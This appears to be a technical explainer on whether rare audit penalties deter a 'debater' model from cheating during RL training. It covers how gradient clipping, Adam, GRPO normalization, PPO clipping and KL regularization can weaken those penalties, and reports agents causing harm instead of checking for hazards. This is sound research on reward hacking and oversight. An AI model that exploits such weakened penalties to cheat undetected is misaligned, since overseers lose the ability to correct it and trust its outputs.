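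## How much of a penalty survives gradient clipping and Adam?

Even if a penalty enters the policy gradient at full size, two later steps usually weaken the link between its size and its effect on the weights. *Gradient clipping* shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold, and the optimizer then turns the gradient into a weight change. For language models, the optimizer is usually Adam or a close relative. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) reports that the developers of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used both steps, with a clipping threshold of 1.0.

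### Clipping one gradient and clipping a batch

A gradient has one number for each parameter, and its norm is its length, the square root of the sum of the squares. Norm clipping leaves a gradient g alone if its norm is at most a threshold c, and otherwise scales it down to length c:

clip(g) = min(1, c/‖g‖) · g.

The direction stays the same. (Reward clipping, by contrast, cuts the score before the algorithm computes any gradient.)

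In the middle setting, with p = 0.02 and M = 100, suppose an undetected flaw contributes a gradient of +1 toward cheating and a detected one contributes −100. The average is 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so training discourages cheating. If the trainer clips each of these gradients to a norm of 1, the average becomes 0.98 − 0.02 = +0.96, and training encourages cheating almost as strongly as it would without audits. For a clipping threshold c between 1 and 100, the average is 0.98 − 0.02c, which is positive when c is below 49. The break-even penalty is also 49, because clipping at c has the same effect here as lowering M to c.

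Most trainers average the gradient over the whole batch before clipping it, which reduces the problem. At a 10% cheating rate, a batch of 512 rollouts contains about 50 flawed arguments. One penalty of 100 brings their average gradient to 1 − 101/50 = −1.02, which only slightly exceeds a threshold of 1 in magnitude. The table gives the average gradient after clipping, with thresholds in units of the gradient from an undetected flaw. Negative numbers discourage cheating.

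| Audit probability p | Penalty M | No clipping | Each rollout clipped at 1 | Batch average clipped at 1 | Batch average clipped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | −1.2 | +0.6 | −0.84 | −1.2 |
| 0.02 | 100 | −1.02 | +0.96 | −0.27 | −1.02 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | −1.001 | +0.998 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

With averaging, training discourages cheating in the first two settings but not in the third. In the third, a batch with one penalty has an average gradient of −39, which clipping cuts to −1 or −10, depending on the threshold. The 95% of batches with no penalty keep their average gradient of +1. When clipping affects every penalized batch, training discourages cheating only if the share of batches with a penalty exceeds 1/(1 + c), where c is the clipping threshold. At a threshold of 10, more than one batch in eleven must contain a penalty, however large M is. With 50 flawed arguments per batch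 at this threshold, a penalty of 2,000 has no more effect than one of about 550. Doubling the batch size raises that limit to about 1,100.

Clipping also shrinks the other rollouts' contribution to the update. If one penalty raises the gradient norm to 39 and the threshold is 1, clipping multiplies the entire gradient by 1/39. The debater then learns almost nothing in that update from the other 511 transcripts, such as how to explain a proof more clearly. This matters little when only 5% of batches contain a penalty.

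### A bias that more training does not remove

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, worked out how large the distortion can be in general. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in the gradient. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent can get arbitrarily close to a point where the true gradient is zero, if its steps are small enough. With clipping, the best general guarantee is a point where the true gradient is of the order of

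min(σ, σ²/c).

They proved that this bias is unavoidable with an example much like the debater's problem. The loss is ½(x + a)² with a small probability and ½x² otherwise, so a rare outcome produces a large gradient in one direction and a common one produces a small gradient in the other. For any threshold up to 2σ, they can choose a and the probability so that clipped training settles where the true gradient is still at least σ/12. A larger threshold reduces the bias, but the bias disappears only when the threshold exceeds the largest possible gradient.

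For a single flawed argument, σ² is about 19, 200 and 4,000 in the three settings, or roughly twice the penalty M. The term σ²/c therefore falls to the size of the average gradient, about 1, only when the clipping threshold c is about 2M, and a threshold that high never clips anything. This is a worst-case bound, so a lower threshold can be enough. In the middle setting, any threshold above 49 gives the right sign. But the same scaling applies to the debater, so a trainer who halves the audit rate and doubles M must also double either the clipping threshold or the batch size.

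Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026), in *Clipped or Unclipped?*, calculated where training ends up when the noise is lopsided. Their loss is μx²/2, with its minimum at x = 0. The noise in the gradient is +a with a small probability p and −b otherwise, where b makes the average zero. If the threshold c lies between b and a, clipped training converges to

x = p(a − c) / ((1 − p)μ).

With p = 0.02, a = 100, μ = 1 and a clipping threshold of 10, training converges towards 1.84 instead of the correct value, 0. Smaller steps and longer runs bring it closer to 1.84 and do not correct the error.

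Suvorikova and colleagues also tested clipping on a click-prediction task, using records of 12.4 million items that a website had displayed. Items that the site had seldom displayed received compensating weights of up to 12,500, so a few records produced very large gradients. They chose a clipping threshold on separate runs and then kept it fixed. At the length of those runs, clipping reduced the error to 0.63 times the error without it. The ratio rose to 0.79 after 4.2 million samples and 1.89 after 33.6 million. A trainer who tested clipping only on a short run could see a real improvement and miss the bias that dominates later.

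### What Adam does with a spike

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m_t = β₁·m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁)·g_t

v_t = β₂·v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)·g_t².

Adam then moves the parameter by α · m_t/(√v_t + ε), where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. β₁ is usually 0.9. The average v covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps. That is 1,000 steps at the common default of β₂ = 0.999, and 20 steps at 0.95, the value used for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. If the gradient is constant, m/√v is 1 whatever the gradient's size, so the parameter moves by one learning rate per step.

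Now suppose that a single gradient of size G arrives and dwarfs all the others. After k more steps, it contributes (1 − β₁)·β₁^k·G to m, while √v is about √(1 − β₂)·β₂^(k/2)·G. G cancels when Adam divides one by the other. Summed over all later steps, the spike moves the parameter by

α · (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) · 1/(1 − β₁/√β₂).

A single penalty large enough to dominate v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, moves a parameter by a total of about 32 times the learning rate at β₂ = 0.999 and about 6 times at β₂ = 0.95. Making that penalty ten times larger moves the parameter no further.

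*Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (Patitucci and Mokhtari, 2026) gives a limit on the size of each individual step that holds whenever β₂ is greater than β₁². The limit is 7.3 times the learning rate for β₂ = 0.999 and 1.2 times for β₂ = 0.95. If β₂ is smaller than β₁², the spike decays faster in v than in m, and a later step can grow with the size of the spike. The usual settings keep β₂ well above β₁².

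A spike also suppresses the ordinary updates that follow it, because v stays high. The batch with one penalty of 2,000 had a gradient 39 times the ordinary size. At β₂ = 0.95, this raises v from 1 to about 77 and cuts ordinary updates to about a ninth of their normal size. After 80 steps they are back to two-thirds. At β₂ = 0.999, the same spike cuts them only to about 63% of normal, but they recover more slowly, reaching 80% after 1,000 steps. *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) simulated Adam with gradients averaging 0.1 and a single spike of 10. The running average m recovered in about 50 steps, while v was still too high after more than 200.

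Under Adam, a severe penalty therefore deters cheating partly by slowing all of the debater's learning for a while, including learning how to cheat.

### Rare penalties against frequent rewards

Under Adam, frequent small gradients can eventually outweigh a rare large one. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018) gives an example with a parameter x confined between −1 and 1. The slope of the loss repeats every three steps: C once, then −1 twice. If C is greater than 2, the best choice is x = −1, but with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), Adam converges to x = +1, the worst possible point. The large gradient raises v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, to about C². Adam therefore divides that gradient by nearly C and moves x toward −1 by only about one learning rate. By the next step v has mostly decayed, and the two small gradients together move x further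 toward +1.

With that β₂, v depends on little more than the latest gradient. But Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ below √β₂, which includes all the usual ones, there is a problem on which Adam fails, even when the gradients are drawn in random order. Their remedy, AMSGrad, divides by the largest v so far instead of the current one, so a large penalty's effect on the step size does not fade. *Divergence Results and Convergence of a Variance Reduced Version of Adam* (Wang and Klabjan, 2026) argues that a single large gradient early in training would then keep this maximum fixed, and the optimizer would no longer adapt its step sizes.

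Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) defend the original algorithm in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*. Reddi and colleagues constructed their counterexamples after fixing β₁ and β₂, but practitioners can tune these settings to their problem. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a dataset divided into batches, Adam approaches a point where the gradient is zero, or at least a neighborhood of one, if β₂ is close enough to 1. The required β₂ depends on the problem and is larger for smaller batches. If β₂ is too small, Adam can diverge to infinity. Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, therefore advises raising β₂ first when Adam performs poorly.

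Heilman and Mohanty then strengthened the case against Adam by showing that, for every fixed choice of β₁ and β₂, it fails on a repeating sequence of slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1, with no gradient larger than 3. Adam also fails on a random version of the sequence, and AdamW and Muon, two other widely used optimizers, fail on the repeating one. But δ has to be small enough for the chosen settings, and tiny when Adam's memory is long. In the debater's terms, the penalty would then only just exceed its break-even value. This counterexample doesn't apply to a trainer who sets M at twice break-even.

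Larger batches aren't guaranteed to remove the problem. Wang and Klabjan constructed a case where Adam fails even though each batch leaves out only one training example. They attribute the failure to the variance of the gradients, and rare, severe penalties increase that variance.

These results are compatible because they differ in what they hold fixed. For the debater, the important factor is how the gap between penalties compares with Adam's memory of about 1/(1 − β₂) steps. The table below shows how far Adam moves a single parameter per step, on average, when β₁ is 0.9 and penalties arrive at regular intervals. Ordinary steps have a gradient of +1 toward cheating. Each penalty has a gradient in the opposite direction, twice as large as the gap in steps, so the plain average is close to −1 in every row.

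| Steps between penalties | Gradient of a penalty | Movement per step, β₂ = 0.95 | Movement per step, β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 100 | −200 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | −2,000 | +0.78 | −0.01 |
| 10,000 | −20,000 | +0.97 | +0.04 |

Movement is measured in multiples of the learning rate, and positive numbers mean more cheating. Training with Adam starts to increase cheating when the gap exceeds about 70 steps at β₂ = 0.95, or about 2,500 at β₂ = 0.999. Larger penalties help a little. Making every penalty ten times larger raises the second limit from 2,500 steps to about 9,000, because v takes longer to fall back. Random audits lead to more cheating than the table suggests, because some gaps are much longer than average and v falls furthest during those.

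The convergence theorems assume that the data stay the same during training. In reinforcement learning, the gap between penalties grows as the debater cheats less, from about 20 batches at 10% cheating to about 195 at 1% when p is 0.001. With β₂ at 0.95, Adam would reduce cheating when the rate is above roughly 3% and increase it when the rate is below that, so cheating would hover around 3% instead of dying out. This calculation covers only one parameter. In a real network, each parameter also receives gradients from many other behaviors, which keep v from falling so low between penalties and should weaken the effect.

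### Why trainers clip anyway

Without clipping, one outlier can ruin a policy. Under plain gradient descent, a gradient 39 times longer than usual produces a step 39 times longer, in a direction that depends mostly on one transcript. The gradient only describes how reward changes near the current weights, so a step that long may not improve the behavior it targets, and it can damage unrelated skills that use the same parameters. Clipping limits this damage, and Koloskova and colleagues found that it also lets trainers use larger steps the rest of the time.

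Huang and colleagues observed gradient spikes up to 1,000 times the typical size during language-model pretraining. Setting the spiked gradients to zero improved the final predictions of a model with 60 million parameters. Zeroing a gradient also discards its direction, so their own optimizer shrinks the spikes instead. It also periodically resets m and v.

*On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021), an early study of this question in reinforcement learning, covered eight simulated robot-control tasks. Extreme gradients became more common as PPO training went on. On freshly sampled data, they were caused by the advantages, mainly the negative ones. Dividing the gradients by the advantages removed the extreme values. Clipping the negative advantages, at a threshold tuned for each task, improved results on five of the eight tasks. Garg and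 colleagues also trained PPO without any of its usual clipping, which includes a limit on changes in action probabilities. Performance deteriorated and training became unstable when they reused each batch for 20 or 30 passes instead of 10.

These findings support clipping when outliers are mostly errors. Garg and colleagues observed that the critic overestimated the value of actions that later received negative advantages, so part of what they clipped was critic error. A large negative advantage after an audit is the most informative number in its batch, but clipping reduces it in the same way.

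Garg and colleagues' proposed alternative would be even worse for the debater. It splits the batch into blocks, averages the gradient within each block and takes a kind of median of the averages. On seven of the eight tasks, this brought PPO without clipping close to the performance of standard PPO. But if a batch of 512 contained one penalty and the trainer split it into eight blocks, the averages from seven blocks would push the debater toward cheating, and so would the median.

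Adam limits how far one spike can move a parameter, so it provides some of the same protection as clipping. But neither corrects the other's bias, because clipping comes first. With p = 0.001, M = 2,000 and a threshold of 10, the average gradient after clipping is +0.46. Raising β₂ would only make Adam follow that average more closely.

A trainer can check whether clipping is weakening the penalty by logging the gradient norm before clipping and comparing batches that contain a penalty with the rest. If the norms of the penalized batches are far above the threshold, clipping is removing much of the penalty. Raising the threshold restores it, but also brings back the risk from outliers. With a threshold of 10 and 50 flawed arguments per batch, auditing 2% of rollouts at M = 100 keeps nearly all of the penalty but requires 20 times as many audits.

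## Why can making the penalty larger have no effect under group-normalized rewards?

GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A large penalty raises that standard deviation almost in proportion to its own size, so the size nearly cancels before gradient clipping or Adam is applied.

### A cap set by the group size

Suppose one answer in a group of G earns −M and the others all earn 0. The mean is −M/G and the standard deviation is M·√(G − 1)/G. The penalized answer's advantage is therefore

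(−M + M/G) / (M·√(G − 1)/G) = −√(G − 1),

and each other answer gets +1/√(G − 1). For G = 8 these are −2.65 and +0.38, whether M is 10 or 2,000. Even a penalty of 0.01 would have the same effect, as long as the other answers tie. Larger groups raise the cap slowly, to 5.57 for G = 32. The cap also depends on what the trainer normalizes together. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agent training that pools individual steps, where 200 pooled values allow advantages of up to about 14.

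When the other answers' rewards differ, the penalty brings their normalized rewards closer together. The table shows a group with two flawed arguments and six honest ones, in which an audit catches at most one of the flaws.

| Penalty M | Caught flaw | Undetected flaw | Each honest argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | – | +1.73 (both flaws) | −0.58 |
| 10 | −2.63 | +0.63 | +0.33 |
| 100 | −2.65 | +0.40 | +0.37 |
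| 2,000 | −2.65 | +0.379 | +0.378 |

With a penalty of M = 2,000, the undetected flaw and the honest arguments get nearly the same advantage. Any other difference in reward, such as a bonus for clear writing, shrinks by the same factor. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that these gaps shrink in proportion to 1/M. It also shows that the squared advantages in a group always sum to the group size, G, so a larger penalty cannot give its group more weight in the update.

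The penalty has no effect on groups in which no audit catches a flaw. If one argument in a group of eight is flawed, its advantage is +2.65 if it escapes and −2.65 if it is caught. Its average advantage is therefore 2.65 · (1 − 2p), which is positive whenever audits cover less than half of all rollouts. Clipping every reward to between −1 and 1 led to the same threshold.

The arithmetic is slightly more complicated when a group has several flaws. The next table gives the average gradient from one group of eight when the debater has a single parameter and cheats 10% of the time. Positive values push the debater toward more cheating.

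| Audit probability p | Penalty M | Mean subtracted only | Divided by standard deviation | Divided, with M ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | −0.095 | +0.108 | +0.106 |
| 0.02 | 100 | −0.080 | +0.199 | +0.199 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | −0.079 | +0.209 | +0.209 |

With the division, training encourages cheating in all three settings, and in the last one about as strongly as without audits. At this rate of cheating, audits would have to cover about 43% of rollouts for training to discourage cheating, however large M is.

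### A test with larger penalties

Dong and colleagues tested this on SafeTask, a benchmark that gives tool-using agents harmless requests. In rare cases, a hidden hazard means that acting directly causes irreversible damage. Checking first avoids the damage but slightly lowers the reward. They trained three models with GRPO on groups of 32 attempts, multiplied every negative reward by 4 or 8, and measured the percentage of hazardous episodes that ended in harm.

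| Model | Before training | GRPO, original penalty | Penalty × 4 | Penalty × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 99.7 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 99.3 | 98.0 | 94.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 95.9 |

The eightfold penalty lowered harm by three to five percentage points, but every model was still less safe than before training. Where harm fell, the agents were not checking more often. Each GRPO figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

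Dong and colleagues blame the use of average reward as well as the normalization, and their own method replaces the average with a risk-averse objective. With the original penalties, acting directly did earn a higher average reward than checking, by between 0.03 and 0.30 per task. At the median hazard rate of 8% and the median penalty of 0.70 for a catastrophe, making the penalty eight times larger lowers the average reward of acting directly by another 0.39, which is enough to make checking the better choice. A method that maximized average reward should then have learned to check in many of the tasks.

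A simplified calculation suggests why GRPO might not teach a model to check for hazards, even when the penalty for harm is enormous. Suppose one attempt in a group of 32 checks first, and each of the others has an 8% chance of meeting the hazard and causing harm. In about 7.5% of such groups, no attempt causes harm. The careful attempt then has the lowest reward because checking has a small penalty, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that small difference into an advantage of −5.57. In the other groups, even an enormous penalty for harm gives the careful attempt an advantage of only about +0.3. Its average advantage across all groups is −0.15, so training discourages checking. The average becomes positive only if the hazard rate is above about 9% or more of the attempts check.

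Running the larger penalties without the division would show how much of the failure is due to normalization, but the ablation does not include that combination.

### Leaving out the division

The simplest fix is to subtract the mean and stop there. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") does this, and so, in effect, do leave-one-out methods such as RLOO, which compare each answer with the average of the others. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the two advantages differ only by a constant:

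reward − group mean = ((G − 1)/G) · (reward − mean of the other answers).

A trainer can absorb this constant, 7/8 for a group of eight, into the learning rate. The leave-one-out update is correct on average, so the expected penalty counts in full again. A related lemma in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* states that, without the division, the expected gradient depends on an audit scheme only through each rollout's chance of an audit and the correction that follows, so the way audits are grouped affects only the noise.

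Removing the division by the group's standard deviation makes updates noisier. In a group with one caught flaw and seven honest arguments, a penalty of 2,000 then produces an advantage of −1,750 for the flaw and +250 for each honest argument. Wang and colleagues trained without the division in their audit experiment, and a few penalized samples dominated each update. Gradient clipping and Adam then reduce the penalty's effect in the ways described earlier.

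Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch raises the cap from 2.65 to about 23 for a batch of 512, but it still shrinks the advantages in batches that contain a large penalty relative to those in batches that do not.

### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that normalizes each part of a reward before adding the parts together, to stop GRPO from erasing differences between combinations of rewards. Suppose there are two separate points to earn, and one answer earns neither while another earns one or both. GRPO gives the two answers advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in either case. GDPO gives the same values when the better answer earns one point, but −1.41 and +1.41 when it earns both, before normalizing these sums across the whole batch.

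Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Removing the division from GRPO restores the size of reward differences, but it can make a model fail completely at one of its goals. In this test, GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its outputs had the correct format.

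GDPO also improved results on mathematics, where the second reward was for staying under a length limit. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% on AIME competition problems after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO, and it exceeded the limit 6.5% of the time after GDPO and 10.8% after GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mainly avoided a loss of accuracy while shortening the answers. In a coding task with three rewards, pass rates were similar, but the model trained with GDPO wrote fewer programs with errors.

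None of these rewards was a rare penalty. For the debater, a trainer could treat winning undetected and getting caught as separate rewards. A penalty would no longer shrink the differences in the first reward, but normalization would still remove M from the second, so the trainer would have to set the penalty's strength with a weight w applied after normalization. In groups with one flawed argument, w has the same break-even value that M originally had, which is 49 at an audit rate of 2%.

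GDPO's last step undoes this by dividing by the batch's standard deviation. At 10% cheating and w = 100, that is about 12.5 for a batch of 512 with one penalty and about 0.76 for a batch with none. The division gives penalty-free batches so much more influence that cheating still increases on average, and raising w further would not reverse this. A trainer could use a fixed scale instead, but Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without batch normalization.

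### Does the division help or harm?

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation as a way to adapt the step size. If a model solves a problem with probability s, its right-or-wrong reward has variance s(1 − s). The paper proves, in a simplified model of the policy, that this variance limits how sharply the expected reward for that problem can curve as the parameters change. An optimizer can safely take larger steps where the curvature is low, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes the steps larger.

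Ge and colleagues tested this on grade-school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After 300 iterations, the division had raised training accuracy by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones. It made no clear difference for a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems. They expected this, because the division helps only when the unsolved problems differ in difficulty.

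*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) reports a larger gap for agents that act over several turns. GRPO averaged 67.5% across four tasks and Dr. GRPO 55.8%. Nearly all the difference came from FrozenLake, a navigation game on slippery ice, where GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO 23.2%. Dr. GRPO also changes how the training loss treats an answer's length, so the division may not explain the whole gap.

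One objection to the division is that it changes what the model optimizes. Bay and Yearick explain that with right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO maximizes 2·arcsin(√s) instead of the success rate s. This gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Critics call this a difficulty bias, but it can be useful. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found that when rewards depend on the other answers in the group, the division can also change the mix of answers that training settles on.

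A second objection is that the division amplifies noise. If all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, their scores differ mainly because the judge is inconsistent, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies those differences. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on scores from a learned reward model. Removing the division raised its win rate on one creative-writing benchmark from 61.1% to 68.1%. Removing it made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

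*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) provides the evidence closest to the debater's problem. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to state the probability of a random yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A prediction of 99% loses 0.01 if the answer is yes and 4.6 if it is no. If the true probability is 80%, predicting 99% usually earns more than predicting 80%, but it earns less on average because of the occasional large loss.

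GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, produced overconfident predictions. In a synthetic test, the model predicted the lowest available probability whenever the true one was below 50% and the highest whenever it was above. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. When Qwen3-4B predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO, which don't use this division, were also well calibrated. Bereket and Leskovec traced the problem to the spread of rewards in each group. Once most predictions are above 50%, rewards vary more when the answer turns out to be no, so GRPO divides the penalty for overconfidence by a larger number than the reward for being right.

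Randomness alone does not make dividing by the standard deviation harmful, since GRPO did much better on FrozenLake, which is also random. But FrozenLake's rewards are right-or-wrong, so no single reward can be thousands of times larger than the rest. With rare audits, the standard deviation also no longer indicates how sharply the debater's expected reward curves. In a group with one caught flaw and M = 2,000, the standard deviation is about 661 because an audit happened to open that transcript. The expected reward curves no more sharply for that prompt than for any other, yet GRPO divides by 661 in one of the few groups that contain evidence against cheating.

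## How do limits on policy change cap what a penalty can do?

Most trainers limit how much a policy can change, through the ratio clipping in PPO and GRPO, KL regularization, or both. Ratio clipping can make the size of a penalty almost irrelevant. KL regularization weakens the effect of a penalty without capping it, and can help if the reference model is honest.

### Where ratio clipping stops a penalty

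For an action with a negative advantage A, PPO's objective, in which ρ is the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, simplifies to

A · max(ρ, 1 − ε).

With ε at 0.2, the gradient that lowers the action's probability is proportional to the advantage A until that probability has fallen by 20% within an update, and zero after that. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gives PPO's loss as |A| · max(0, ε − s(ρ − 1)), where s is the sign of A and ρ is the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. The penalty M affects only the weight |A|, so it doesn't change the point at which the loss reaches zero, which depends only on ε.

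In the last setting, with p = 0.001, one penalty of 2,000 cut cheating from 10% to below 0.4% in a single unclipped update. If PPO divides the same update into many small steps, cheating falls only to about 8%. It then rises almost back to 10% within three batches without penalties, compared with about 275 batches after the unclipped update.

A higher learning rate makes this worse, because each batch without penalties can then raise the probability of cheating by up to 20%. If every update goes as far as the clip allows, a batch with a penalty multiplies that probability by 0.8, and a batch without one multiplies it by 1.2. The probability then falls over time only if more than 45% of batches contain a penalty.

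| Audit probability p | Penalty M | Batches with a penalty, at 10% cheating | Where cheating settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | over 99.9% | about 0.6% |
| 0.02 | 100 | 64% | about 6% |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 5% | near 100% |

In the last setting, even a debater that always cheated would receive a penalty in only 40% of batches, so no value of M would stop the rise.

Huang, Hsieh and colleagues proved that a version of PPO with clipping converges to the best policy, and that ε changes the speed of convergence only by a constant factor. Their proof for the simplest case, a policy stored as a table, assumes that the algorithm knows each action's true advantage. Cheating has a negative true advantage in all three settings, so under that assumption every update would reduce cheating. They also argue that estimated advantages usually have the wrong sign only when they are close to zero, where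 the error does little harm. An undetected flaw is an exception, because its estimated advantage has the wrong sign and is about +1, far from zero.

Newer versions of the clip change this balance. *DAPO* (2025) raises only the upper limit, to give unlikely tokens more room to become likely. It keeps the lower limit because loosening it would push these tokens' probabilities to zero. If the upper limit were 1.3 and the lower one stayed at 0.8, 54% of batches would have to contain a penalty. DPPO, which *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) uses, limits the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio. With a limit of 0.1, a penalty could take a flawed choice from 10% to zero in one update, but a batch without penalties could take it from 1% to 11%.

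### When the clip does not bind

On the first gradient step after sampling, the current policy is still the one that produced the samples, so every ratio is 1 and the clip does nothing. *A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) showed that PPO with one step per batch is equivalent to A2C, an older method without a clip, if the other settings match. In a test on a pole-balancing task, the two produced exactly the same model. A trainer who takes one step per batch would therefore get the full drop in cheating from one penalty, unless gradient norm clipping or Adam shortens the step.

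Even with several steps per batch, the clip is not a strict bound. It removes the incentive to move a ratio further out of range but does not limit the ratio itself (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). The ratio can still change because other samples can move the same parameters, and an optimizer with momentum keeps moving in the direction of earlier gradients. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) observed ratios above 4, against an upper limit of 1.2, on almost all of their benchmark tasks. The condition under which an out-of-range ratio moves even further out held for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. Their remedy reverses the gradient outside the range, which would make the cap on a penalty firmer.

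The clip also leaves a penalty active if the action has become more likely since sampling. The gradient is then proportional to ρA, so a penalty counts twice as much against an argument whose probability has doubled. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) treats this as a source of instability because the update then has no size limit. Some trainers add a "dual clip", described in *UP* (2026), that sets the gradient to zero when ρ exceeds a second threshold. For the debater, this would remove the penalty on a flawed argument that had become much more likely.

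For a language model, the 20% limit usually applies to each token. If a flawed step is ten tokens long and each token becomes 20% less likely, the probability of the whole step falls by 89%. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) clips whole responses instead. Its ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, according to *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026), so the same limit would still allow this 89% fall. The cap is therefore tightest when cheating depends on a single token, such as the choice between "proved" and "unproved". Increases also compound. If each of the ten tokens becomes 20% more likely, the step becomes about six times as likely.

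Removing the clip is risky for a trainer who takes many steps per batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* compared several limits on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit.

### What KL regularization does to the odds

KL regularization changes the policy that training aims for. The trainer maximizes

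Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the sums run over all possible outputs y, and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) solves this by introducing a multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β − λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

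where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as an update on evidence, with the reference model as the starting belief and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence from the reward.

Because audits are random, r(y) is the average reward of an argument over many possible audits. If all flawed arguments have the same average reward, Z cancels when we divide the probability of cheating by that of honesty:

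log-odds of cheating = log-odds in the reference model + (reward of a flawed argument − reward of an honest one)/β.

The next table shows how far the log-odds of cheating move from their value in the reference model. In the last two columns, the trainer caps every penalty at 5, perhaps to keep updates stable.

| Audit probability p | Penalty M | Shift, β = 1 | Shift, β = 0.1 | Capped at 5, β = 1 | Capped at 5, β = 0.1 |
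|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | −1.2 | −12 | −0.2 | −2 |
| 0.02 | 100 | −1.02 | −10.2 | +0.88 | +8.8 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | −1.001 | −10.01 | +0.99 | +9.9 |

In the last two settings, the cap turns an incentive not to cheat into an incentive to cheat. Suppose the reference model cheats 10% of the time and audits cover 2% of rollouts. With the full penalty, the best policy cheats 3.9% of the time at β = 1 and about four times in a million at β = 0.1. With the capped penalty, it cheats 21% of the time at β = 1 and 99.9% at β = 0.1. A smaller β strengthens whichever incentive the rewards create.

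### Does KL regularization cap deterrence?

Leaving the reference model is costly, so one might expect KL regularization to limit how much a penalty can deter. But the shift in log-odds keeps growing in proportion to M, and the total cost of giving up a behavior is finite. If the reference model cheats with probability q, the closest policy that never cheats is the reference model restricted to honest arguments. Each honest argument becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely, so the divergence is

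KL = −ln(1 − q).

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no fully valid policy is closer to the reference model than the reference model conditioned on valid outputs. Removing a behavior that occurs 10% of the time this way gives a KL divergence of 0.105 nats, equivalent to losing about 0.01 in reward at β = 0.1. The table shows this divergence and the penalty needed to reduce cheating to 1% when audits cover 2% of rollouts.

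| Cheating in the reference model | Cost of removing it, in nats | M needed, β = 0.1 | M needed, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105 | 61 | 169 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 72 | 279 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 95 | 509 |

Without KL regularization, the break-even penalty is 49. At β = 0.1, the required penalty is only modestly higher unless cheating is already common in the reference model. At β = 1, it is much higher, but a large enough penalty can still offset the effect of the regularization.

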